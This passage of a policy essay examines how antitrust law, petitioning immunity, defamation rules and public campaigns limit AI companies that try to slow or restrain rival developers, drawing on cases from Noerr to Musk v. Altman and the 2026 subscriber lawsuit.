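The first lawsuit over the pacing statements alleges a mutual restraint among several companies, not one aimed at a single company. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. The alleged victims are the companies' own customers. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026).

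The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", a phrase TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) quotes from the complaint. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". For the confirmation, they point to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety discussions would need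 an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

The court first has to decide whether this is enough to let the case proceed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own. Executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily promised to do anything, and their public replies set no dates, limits or penalties. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing how to test models. He also didn't mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends heavily on Musk's public reply.

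Proving a loss will be difficult too. Six days after the essay, no subscriber could point to a worse product. The plaintiffs can now cite an actual slowdown, Anthropic's later delay of its next training run, but Anthropic announced the delay as its own decision, and the plaintiffs concede that such a decision is lawful. Their request for an injunction is easier to support because they need to show only a threatened loss.

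If S and T agreed to hold R back, R would have a much stronger case than these subscribers do, because it could name the day its supplier cut it off and calculate what that cost. If S and T publicly praised each other's warnings about R and R's suppliers then dropped it, R could also build a complaint as the plaintiffs did in *Buist*, without seeing any internal documents.

### The argument over an exemption

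Some of the companies would prefer to change the law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had already tried to change it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

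Ferguson's suspicion isn't entirely fair, because a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown might well ask for both a law, which would bind everyone, and an exemption, which would let the willing companies start sooner. But a company that only wanted protection from competition would ask for the same things, so outsiders can infer little about motive from the request.

Critics of the companies are just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official mentioned in the same article was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

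Official guidance has more support than an antitrust exemption. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead notes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI developers. He wants new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidelines would bind only the federal agencies, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue.

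Felstead's cleaner solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He opposes any general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism that companies can't use to hide ordinary collusion.

Others think existing law is less of an obstacle than Felstead does. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several were content with the rule of reason plus some guidance. They suggested companies could ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an advance opinion on a plan. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive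 standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* may prevent even the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, which supports Felstead's worry. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the panel's balance of opinion doesn't show what antitrust lawyers in general think.

Felstead and Miller may disagree less than it seems. Companies can easily defend sharing test methods and reporting incidents as joint safety work under the rule of reason. Felstead is mainly concerned about a binding pause, which limits output and is much harder to defend.

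Almost all of this debate is about mutual restraint, but the wording of an exemption could also change what companies may do to a target. The members of a pact to slow down would want to pressure any developer that refused to join, perhaps by asking chip makers and cloud providers to cut it off. A broad exemption for "measures necessary to coordinate the pace of development" might permit this, and the companies in the pact would then decide which competitors could buy chips.

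Congress has dealt with a similar problem in insurance. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the industry from federal antitrust law where the states regulate it, but the Sherman Act still applies to agreements to boycott, coerce or intimidate. An AI exemption with the same limit would let S, T and R slow down together. If R refused to join, S and T could not agree to boycott or coerce it, and would have to ask the government to restrain it.

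## Asking courts and governments to restrain a rival

American law gives companies much more freedom to ask the government to restrain a competitor than to restrain it themselves. S and T would risk triple damages if they agreed to cut off R's compute, but they can lobby together for a law that does the same thing, even if their only motive is to win R's customers. Lawyers call this protection petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

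### The railroads' campaign against the truckers

The first of these, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), arose after 24 railroads, which were losing long-distance freight business to trucks, hired a public relations firm to turn the public and legislators against the truckers. The firm argued in its material that heavy trucks damaged the roads, ignored weight limits and made driving dangerous. Much of this material appeared to come from independent civic groups, although the firm had prepared it and the railroads had paid for it. The governor of Pennsylvania then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

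The truckers sued, and the trial court found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy them as competitors, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. It reasoned that a representative government depends on people telling it what they want, and that those who hope to profit from a law probably supply much of the information governments need. It called the deception "reprehensible" but held that the Sherman Act regulates business rather than politics. The truckers may also have lost customers because of the campaign, which the Court treated as a side effect of a sincere effort to change the law. The truckers had used front groups too. Pennsylvania later passed a law allowing heavier trucks.

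S would be in much the same position as the railroads, with a safety argument that also served its business interests. It could run advertisements to call R reckless and urge Congress to act, and R would have no antitrust claim. R could still sue for defamation if S lied. The Court also noted that nobody had shown that the railroads directly asked customers to stop using trucks. If S used its advertisements to tell R's customers to cancel their subscriptions, it would have a weaker case for immunity.

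### Where the protection stops

The immunity doesn't cover a "mere sham", in which a company pretends to seek government action in order to damage a competitor directly. Lawsuits are especially easy to abuse this way, because R has to pay lawyers and hand over documents even if S loses.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for sham lawsuits in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A Palm Springs hotel rented films on videodisc to its guests. Eight film studios sued it for copyright infringement and lost, and the hotel claimed that their lawsuit had been an illegal attack on a competitor. The Court said that judges should decide such claims in two steps:

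1. They ask whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win it.
2. Only if it was baseless do they consider motive. They then ask whether the company was using the legal process itself as a weapon, whatever the result.

The hotel failed at the first step because other courts had accepted a similar argument about private screening rooms, which made the studios' case reasonable even though they lost. The hotel therefore couldn't demand evidence of their motives. Under this test, S may bring an arguable claim against R even if it mainly wants to slow R down. S would lose this protection if it filed one baseless claim after another, and *Noerr* doesn't excuse lying to a judge.

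Courts treat private standards bodies differently from legislatures. In *Allied Tube*, steel companies packed a fire-safety meeting with recruits, whose group leaders told them by walkie-talkie when to vote, and won 394 to 390. The companies claimed immunity because many states and cities routinely turned the code into law. The jury had found that the largest steel company acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic tubing was unsafe, and the fear that the tubing would give off toxic fumes in a fire had some scientific basis. The U.S. Supreme Court still refused to protect the company, because it had helped make the decision rather than just trying to persuade the decision-makers. It could have lobbied the same states and cities directly with full immunity.

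The Court added that companies can't claim immunity for a boycott by saying they meant it to spur legislation. S and T therefore couldn't jointly boycott R to show Congress that it needs to act.

European law has a similar test for lawsuits. In *ITT Promedia* (1998), an EU court accepted that a dominant company's lawsuit is an abuse of its position only if the claim is manifestly unfounded and part of a plan to eliminate competition. The law is stricter about misleading officials. In *AstraZeneca* (2012), the European Court of Justice upheld a finding that a drug company had abused its position by giving patent offices misleading information to keep cheaper competitors out.

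### Rules that cost a rival more

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why a company might want a rule that also binds itself. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money at first and may never recover it. Raising the rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival survives. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to company S's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rival R's, and the market price rises by $2. S then earns $1 more per customer, and R earns $1 less.

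In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the other case behind the immunity's name, a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mining companies had lobbied for a higher minimum wage on government coal contracts, knowing that small mines would struggle to pay it. The Supreme Court held that the lobbying was immune.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that moral and commercial supporters often want the same rule. Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they can then sell illegal liquor without competition. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons while pleasing both groups. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI and described executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. But a developer can have both moral and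 commercial motives, and a rule isn't bad just because some of its supporters have a commercial interest in it.

A rule also has a large safety advantage over hostile action because it can change how R builds its models. Suppose a law makes R more careful and lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2. The overall risk then falls from 0.26 to 0.21, about twice the reduction from cutting R's chance of being first by three-fifths. If the law also lowers U's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.2, the overall risk falls to 0.18. But if the law binds only R, and complying shifts a 0.1 chance of being first from R to U, the overall risk falls only to 0.24.

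So S's sincerity matters less than whether the rule would also bind other dangerous developers. If the rule would stop R's model but allow a model from S with the same test results, its target is R. It also matters whether R could comply by becoming safer, which it couldn't do if the rule depended on who founded R or where it has its headquarters. Thresholds are suspect too, because a law covering only developers with more than 100 million users might restrict R and exempt U, even though having fewer users doesn't make U's models safer.

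A rule may name a single developer and still be legal. The US Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing a named person or company without a trial, but it lets them guard against future harm. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's software in government systems because the ban guarded against such harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to a law that named TikTok.

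### *Musk v. Altman*

The most prominent attempt to restrain a frontier developer through the courts came from a competitor. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. xAI later joined the suit.

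In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. xAI also claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors. xAI relied mainly on news articles and admitted that it couldn't produce a statement from any investor confirming this. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned some investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. xAI did not deny raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

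The following month OpenAI (2025) countersued, writing that Musk had "tried every tool available to harm OpenAI", including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. Musk's lawyers replied that petitioning immunity protected his letters to regulators, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025).

In August 2025 the judge let the counterclaims over Musk's publicised $97 billion offer continue (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). California's litigation privilege did not cover Musk's statements to the media about the offer because they were too far removed from the courtroom (Mealey's, 2025, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*). S should therefore expect more protection for what it tells a judge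 than for what it tells reporters.

The trial took place in spring 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

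The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, according to the German broadcaster DW.

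Before the trial, Musk asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity. He would not have received the money, but he could still have gained from weakening a rival. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy argues that if Musk can't control OpenAI, he is better off with it as a small, pure nonprofit. The trial also couldn't have settled whether OpenAI was dangerous. When Musk's lawyers asked what an AI safety expert could discuss on the stand, the judge excluded the risk of human extinction as a topic.

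In another case, Musk's companies accused Apple and OpenAI of using ChatGPT's place on the iPhone to shut out competitors. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that the companies resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026 but are still pursuing OpenAI. After xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI was dismissed a second time, OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

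The main lawsuit would be hard to call a sham, since a judge thought parts of it were strong enough for a jury. Losing several weaker cases in a row wouldn't prove a pattern of abuse, but it would strengthen OpenAI's argument that there was one.

### Asking officials to act

In December 2024 Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that OpenAI shouldn't be able to raise money as a charity and then hand the benefits to investors, and it supported Musk's effort to represent the public in court. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to free the company from the nonprofit's control, and in October Bonta let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that the safety committee have the power to halt a release.

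Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead with conditions instead of stopping it as Meta had asked, which was arguably better for the public. Stopping it would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, while the conditions gave people inside OpenAI more power over safety. We can't tell how much Meta's letter contributed to this outcome, because charities and former OpenAI employees were also pressing Bonta.

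OpenAI has also asked the government to act against a competitor. In March 2025 it told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that threaten privacy or security. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI wasn't asking to stop people from using DeepSeek, but wanted other countries to get American chips on condition that their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. The White House's AI plan that July called for government evaluations of Chinese models, not a general ban.

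Anthropic has lobbied for a broader restriction, one on selling advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it asked the US government to tighten the rules for countries that smugglers route chips through. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. The government dropped those rules the next month.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule because a Chinese developer remains subject to them no matter how careful it is. Anthropic, however, defends them mainly on national security grounds.

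These requests were public, so their targets could answer them, which makes them less worrying than private influence. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, had tried to block a data-centre deal in Abu Dhabi involving OpenAI unless xAI was included. The deal went ahead without xAI.

### Election money and the charge of capture

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta financed its own political funds.

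After the November elections, the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought that AI as an issue had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence of how much the money mattered. Both sides were fighting mainly over rules for the whole industry, so this spending is a poor example of interference aimed at one developer.

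Critics say Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its heaviest duties. He added that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups because they are among its most important customers. Altman had similarly told the Senate in 2023 that licensing shouldn't burden smaller companies.

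These are a good defence against the charge of crushing small companies, but a less convincing one against the charge of hurting a large rival. They also create a safety problem, because a revenue threshold could exempt U, the most reckless of the four. A threshold based on the capabilities of a developer's models would be harder to apply, but it could cover U without burdening every start-up.

### When the state picks the target

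The moral case for going to a court or regulator is strongest when S is unsure of its own judgement, because a public body can hear R's reply, demand evidence and reject S's request. For example, xAI's complaint about investors failed when a judge asked for proof, but a chip supplier that heard the same complaint privately might have believed it.

But the process can be slow. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024 and got a verdict 21 months later, by which time OpenAI had finished restructuring. A state can act much faster when it decides for itself, but it may not choose to restrain the most dangerous developer.

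The US government's dispute with Anthropic is a warning about asking governments to restrain a rival. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused these limits and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. The label restricts military contractors' use of Claude.

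The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

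Every developer can influence its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google. The government could answer that only Anthropic had tried to limit what the military did with its models, but that is a reason to buy from another developer, not a reason for the designation. Competitors could benefit from the designation without asking for it. OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, publicly opposed it.

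A government that could slow any developer it chose could easily do more harm than good. Suppose it lowers either R's or S's chance of being first by 0.1, and the other developers' chances rise in proportion. The overall risk falls by 0.008 if it picks R and rises by 0.02 if it picks S, so risk rises on average if the government picks S more than about 29% of the time. An official who dislikes S's politics, or who depends on R for military software, might well pick S that often.

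S therefore has both a selfish and a moral reason to ask for a general rule with published criteria, a hearing for the accused developer and an appeal to a court. When S reports a violation, it should also tell the regulator what it stands to gain, so the regulator can discount its evidence accordingly.

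## Public campaigns against a named company

S can slow R without a judge or a regulator if it can turn the public against R. A campaign can drive away R's customers and recruits before anyone has checked whether the accusations are true, so its methods and funders matter.

Critics may call R careless or rank it against S, T and U. They can ask customers to boycott R, or protest outside its office to make their objection visible. They can also press R's cloud provider or investors to drop it. Losing either could hurt R more than losing subscribers, but this tactic puts pressure on people who may have little to do with the danger. All of these tactics leave people free to disagree, unlike intimidation, which makes R's staff or suppliers fear for their safety whether or not they think R has done anything wrong.

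### What critics may say

In the United States, R can sue a critic who damages its reputation with a false statement of fact. Calling R "reckless" is usually an opinion, which courts don't punish, but claiming that R skipped a safety test it actually ran is a statement of fact. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a prominent company generally also has to prove that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. English law is harder on critics because they usually have to prove that what they said was true, though a company must first show serious financial loss.

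S has to be more careful than a campaign group. Under the federal Lanham Act, R can sue a competitor over false or misleading advertising without proving that the competitor knew it was false. Suppose S advertises that its models passed a safety test and R's failed one, but the tests were different. R could argue that the comparison misleads customers even though every word is true. A campaign group that published the same comparison wouldn't face this kind of claim, because it isn't selling anything.

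### Boycotts by citizens and by competitors

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to win demands for racial equality. "Store watchers" wrote down the names of Black customers who broke the boycott, and organisers read them aloud at church meetings. A few people also used violence. The merchants sued, and a state judge held 130 defendants liable for about $1.25 million.

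In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the state courts' ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects the nonviolent parts of such a boycott, including naming people who broke it, because speech remains protected even when it embarrasses others or coerces them into acting. The merchants could recover only losses caused by violence, and only from the people responsible for it.

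A group that urged customers to leave R because of the danger to the public would have a strong claim to the same protection. The claim isn't certain, because the justices emphasised that the Mississippi boycotters were asserting constitutional rights, and there is no constitutional right to have AI developed carefully. The justices also left open how far a narrowly written law could restrict pressure on third parties. Congress already bans unions from some of this pressure, but the ban doesn't cover campaign groups, so a campaign group could probably ask the public to complain to R's cloud provider.

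Competitors have much less protection. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The criminal courts came close to collapse, and the city gave in within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the higher fees had given defendants better representation. It still ruled against the lawyers because they were competitors who wanted more money, whereas the Mississippi boycotters "sought no special advantage for themselves". The lawyers' joint refusal to take new cases was illegal, although their publicity and lobbying were lawful.

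So S and T couldn't defend a group boycott of R by calling it political. It's less clear what would happen if S paid a campaign group to organise a boycott by R's customers, because the customers would be acting as citizens but S would profit from each one who left.

### Edison against Westinghouse

Thomas Edison's dispute with George Westinghouse shows how a company with a real safety concern can misuse it. Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current, which was relatively safe but required too much copper to transmit over long distances. Westinghouse's alternating current travelled far at high voltage, and transformers lowered the voltage before it reached homes.

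The danger from high-voltage wires was real. In June 1888 the electrical engineer Harold Brown began a campaign in the New York press against alternating current. *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post* names three people whom electric wires had killed that spring. Brown wanted New York to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have made it almost useless over long distances. Edison seems to have sincerely shared the concern, since he had predicted in a private letter in 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months.

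Brown denied working for Edison, but Edison lent him a laboratory and an assistant. In public demonstrations and tests for officials, Brown killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current. He also advised on New York's new electric chair and won the contract to supply its generators. He chose Westinghouse machines so that the public would associate them with death.

In August 1889 the New York Sun printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's office. In one of them, *Letter from Frank Seymour Hastings to Harold P Brown*, the treasurer of Edison's company asked Brown to send a pamphlet to a list of Missouri officials. Other letters show that Brown, while advising the city of Scranton as its expert, asked Edison for a testimonial to help him keep alternating current out of the city, and that Edison sent one. Brown also asked Edison to approve $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the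 executions and for a public test meant to embarrass Westinghouse. He hoped this would "head off investors, and prick the bubble".

Brown proposed that another electrical company, Thomson-Houston, should appear to be behind the scheme. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) explains that Thomson-Houston suited this role because the public didn't associate it with opposition to Westinghouse. Hughes considers the letters authentic, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever stole them. Brown also seems to have exaggerated the danger of alternating current. By 1890 he was blaming it for thirty deaths, but Westinghouse's investigators, who also had an interest in the result, found only one that it might have caused.

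The exposure didn't stop Brown. That October a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd, and reporters wanted Brown's opinion again. City health officials recommended a limit of 260 volts, according to Brown's *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*. Instead, New York cut down dangerous overhead lines and required companies to bury their wires. Edison had opposed burying high-voltage wires and wanted a voltage limit, which would have removed his competitor as well as the danger.

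Virginia's legislature considered a voltage limit in early 1890. According to Hughes, opponents of the bill pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen towns with electricity used Edison's system. The bill failed, as did a similar one in Ohio. In August New York carried out its first execution by electric chair, and the first shock failed to kill the prisoner.

The campaign did not stop alternating current from spreading. Edison's own company began developing alternating-current equipment in 1890 and merged with Thomson-Houston in 1892 to form General Electric. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current in 1893. The campaign may have frightened some customers and investors, but alternating current was so much cheaper over long distances that even its main opponent adopted it.

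### Why a hidden sponsor matters

Companies still use Edison's method. In 2011 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, secretly working for Facebook, offered to help a privacy researcher, Christopher Soghoian, write an opinion piece attacking a Google feature. Soghoian asked who was paying, and when the firm wouldn't say, he published the emails. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had paid the consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed critical letters and opinion pieces in local newspapers without revealing Meta's role, and it promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends, some of which had started on Facebook.

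AI campaigners make similar accusations. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* alleges that the political fund Leading the Future has paid TikTok influencers to stoke fear of an AI race with China. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and QuitGPT is campaigning against it.

Google's feature may well have deserved criticism, but a hidden sponsor keeps the audience from judging how much weight to give that criticism. Suppose a reader thinks R is as likely to be careless as not, and that an honest critic is twice as likely to attack R if it is careless. After hearing one critic, the reader should put the chance that R is careless at 67%. After hearing three independent critics, the reader should put it at 89%. But if S paid all three and would have done so whether or not R was careless, their criticism is not evidence of carelessness, and the figure should still be 50%.

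S can avoid this deception by putting its name on its advertisements. In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials under its own name that mocked chatbots that show them. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest", but viewers knew which company had paid for them and could judge them with that in mind.

### When companies give in

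*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (Brayden King, 2008) studied more than 100 boycotts of American companies that the national press reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation were already declining. King has since said that about a quarter of boycotts that get national coverage win some concession. The share for all boycotts is probably lower, because unreported boycotts are unlikely to worry a company.

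In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), King and Sarah Soule also examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Around the time of a protest, the company's share price fell by 0.4% to 1% relative to what the wider market would have predicted. Prices fell more when the protest was about workers or consumers or got more coverage, and less when the company had already been in the news a great deal.

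That last result is discouraging for anyone protesting against a frontier developer, since these companies are in the news every day. A 1% fall is also too small to slow a company down. The research suggests that campaigns work mainly by making a company want to end the bad publicity, so they are better suited to getting R to run a particular safety test than to getting it to stop building AI.

### Where ChatGPT's customers went

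QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel ChatGPT, began in January 2026. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported the organisers' claim of 700,000 pledges in February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that people gave political reasons for leaving, including a $25 million donation by Brockman to a fund supporting President Trump.

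The boycott grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused its terms. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were 295% higher than the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the most downloaded app in the US.

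These figures make the boycott look more damaging than it was, because they compare one day with the next and don't show what share of users left. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that the boycotters were few compared with ChatGPT's total users, and that ChatGPT's share of the US app market had already been falling. Marketing professor Daniel McCarthy says in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards, while Anthropic's rose sharply. He thinks the publicity attracted new users to AI assistants in general, making up for those who left ChatGPT.

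In surveys by Epoch AI, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week also rose, from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. Epoch AI didn't ask why people used Claude, and it ran the first survey after the boycott's biggest weekend, so the results can't show how much of the increase the boycott caused.

Most paying customers stayed with ChatGPT. According to the data company YipitData, 80.4% of Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying for it six months later. Among those who paid for both, the figure was 72.5%. People may find it easier to join a boycott when they already use the alternative, but some of those who canceled ChatGPT probably did so to avoid paying for two services.

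The boycott may have helped change OpenAI's policy, though. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman admitted the company shouldn't have rushed the deal and said he would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. This fits King's finding about media attention, but OpenAI's own staff were also objecting.

As with engineers and chips, a boycott over safety reduces the danger only if R's customers mostly go to safer developers. Organisers can influence this by recommending an alternative, but then they appear to be promoting S's products. Marcus (2026) avoids this problem in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* by calling for a boycott of the whole technology, arguing that the frontier developers are knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent. That would be fairer to R, but people would have to give up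 much more than if they switched to another chatbot.

Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. If OpenAI listed, protesters could try to lower its share price.

### Hunger strikes and safety grades

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Two other protesters, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly to pause if the other developers did too, which was an easier demand to grant. Neither company paused. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone joined it, but he had long favoured international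 cooperation, so the strikers may not have influenced him.

Protesters have also tried disruption. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before the authorities removed them. The First Amendment protects protesting on the pavement outside, but not trespassing.

Safety grades put less pressure on a company but give the public more information. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade seven developers. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta got Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. There is little evidence that such grades have led customers to switch developers. Unlike a campaign against R alone, they also cover U, so customers who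 leave R can see which developers to avoid. But graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so grades may be too low for secretive developers and too high for those with impressive documents.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A targeted company can also fight back against its critics in court. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. It demanded documents about their funding and any links to Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said OpenAI also demanded private messages about California's AI safety bill. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers then refused to cover the group.

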